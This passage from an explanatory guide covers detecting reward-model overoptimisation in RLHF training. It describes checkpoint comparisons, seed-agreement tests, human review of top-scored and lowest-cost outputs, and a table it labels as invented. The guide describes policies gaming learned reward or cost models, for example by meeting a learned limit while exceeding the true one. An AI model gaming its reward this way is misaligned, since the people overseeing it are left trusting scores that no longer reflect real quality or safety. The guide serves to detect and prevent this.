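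Wolf and colleagues found that starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

### Checks for a finished model

The first check is the reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs of the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76% of pairs of those responses, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. With 200 labelled pairs of each kind, a team would easily detect a difference that large. A smaller drop may just mean that the policy's answers are closer to each other in quality, so the team should have two people label some pairs of each kind and see whether their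 agreement drops too.

The policy's outputs change during training, so the team also needs judgements of later checkpoints. In the invented example below, judges compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting policy's on 400 prompts:

| Policy checkpoint | Average reward-model score | Judges prefer its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 55% |

The score keeps rising, but the fall from 64% to 55% is about 2.6 standard errors, so the team should keep the second checkpoint. A language model used as the judge should not have been trained on the same preference data as the reward model, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator fine-tuned on that data missed some of the overoptimisation that an independent one detected.

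The team can also repeat the comparison between three seeds on the policy's own answers, which requires no new labels. For each of a few hundred prompts, each reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the starting policy, then the best of 16 from the trained one. Two unrelated models would agree by chance about 6% of the time. If the models agree much less on the trained policy's answers than on the starting policy's, the policy has probably reached outputs on which the preference data don't determine the scores. High agreement is less informative, because all three models may share a bias. Adding a reward model built on a different pretrained network makes the check stricter.

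People also need to read the highest-scored outputs, where shared errors are most likely to appear. For each of 100 prompts, the team can show reviewers the top-scored answer and a random one from the same 16, in random order and without the scores. If reviewers prefer the top-scored answer only about half the time, the reward model adds little. The team should also measure how long the top answers are and how often they contain lists or refusals, and compare these figures with those for the preferred responses in the training data.

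For a cost model, reviewers should read the answers with the lowest costs, since the policy learns to produce more of those. The scores can't replace this review because a policy can meet its learned limit and still exceed the true one, as the Button policy did.

If a check fails, the team can add the new labels to the old ones, retrain the reward model and restart the policy from its original checkpoint. The team then needs another set of fresh labels to check the result.
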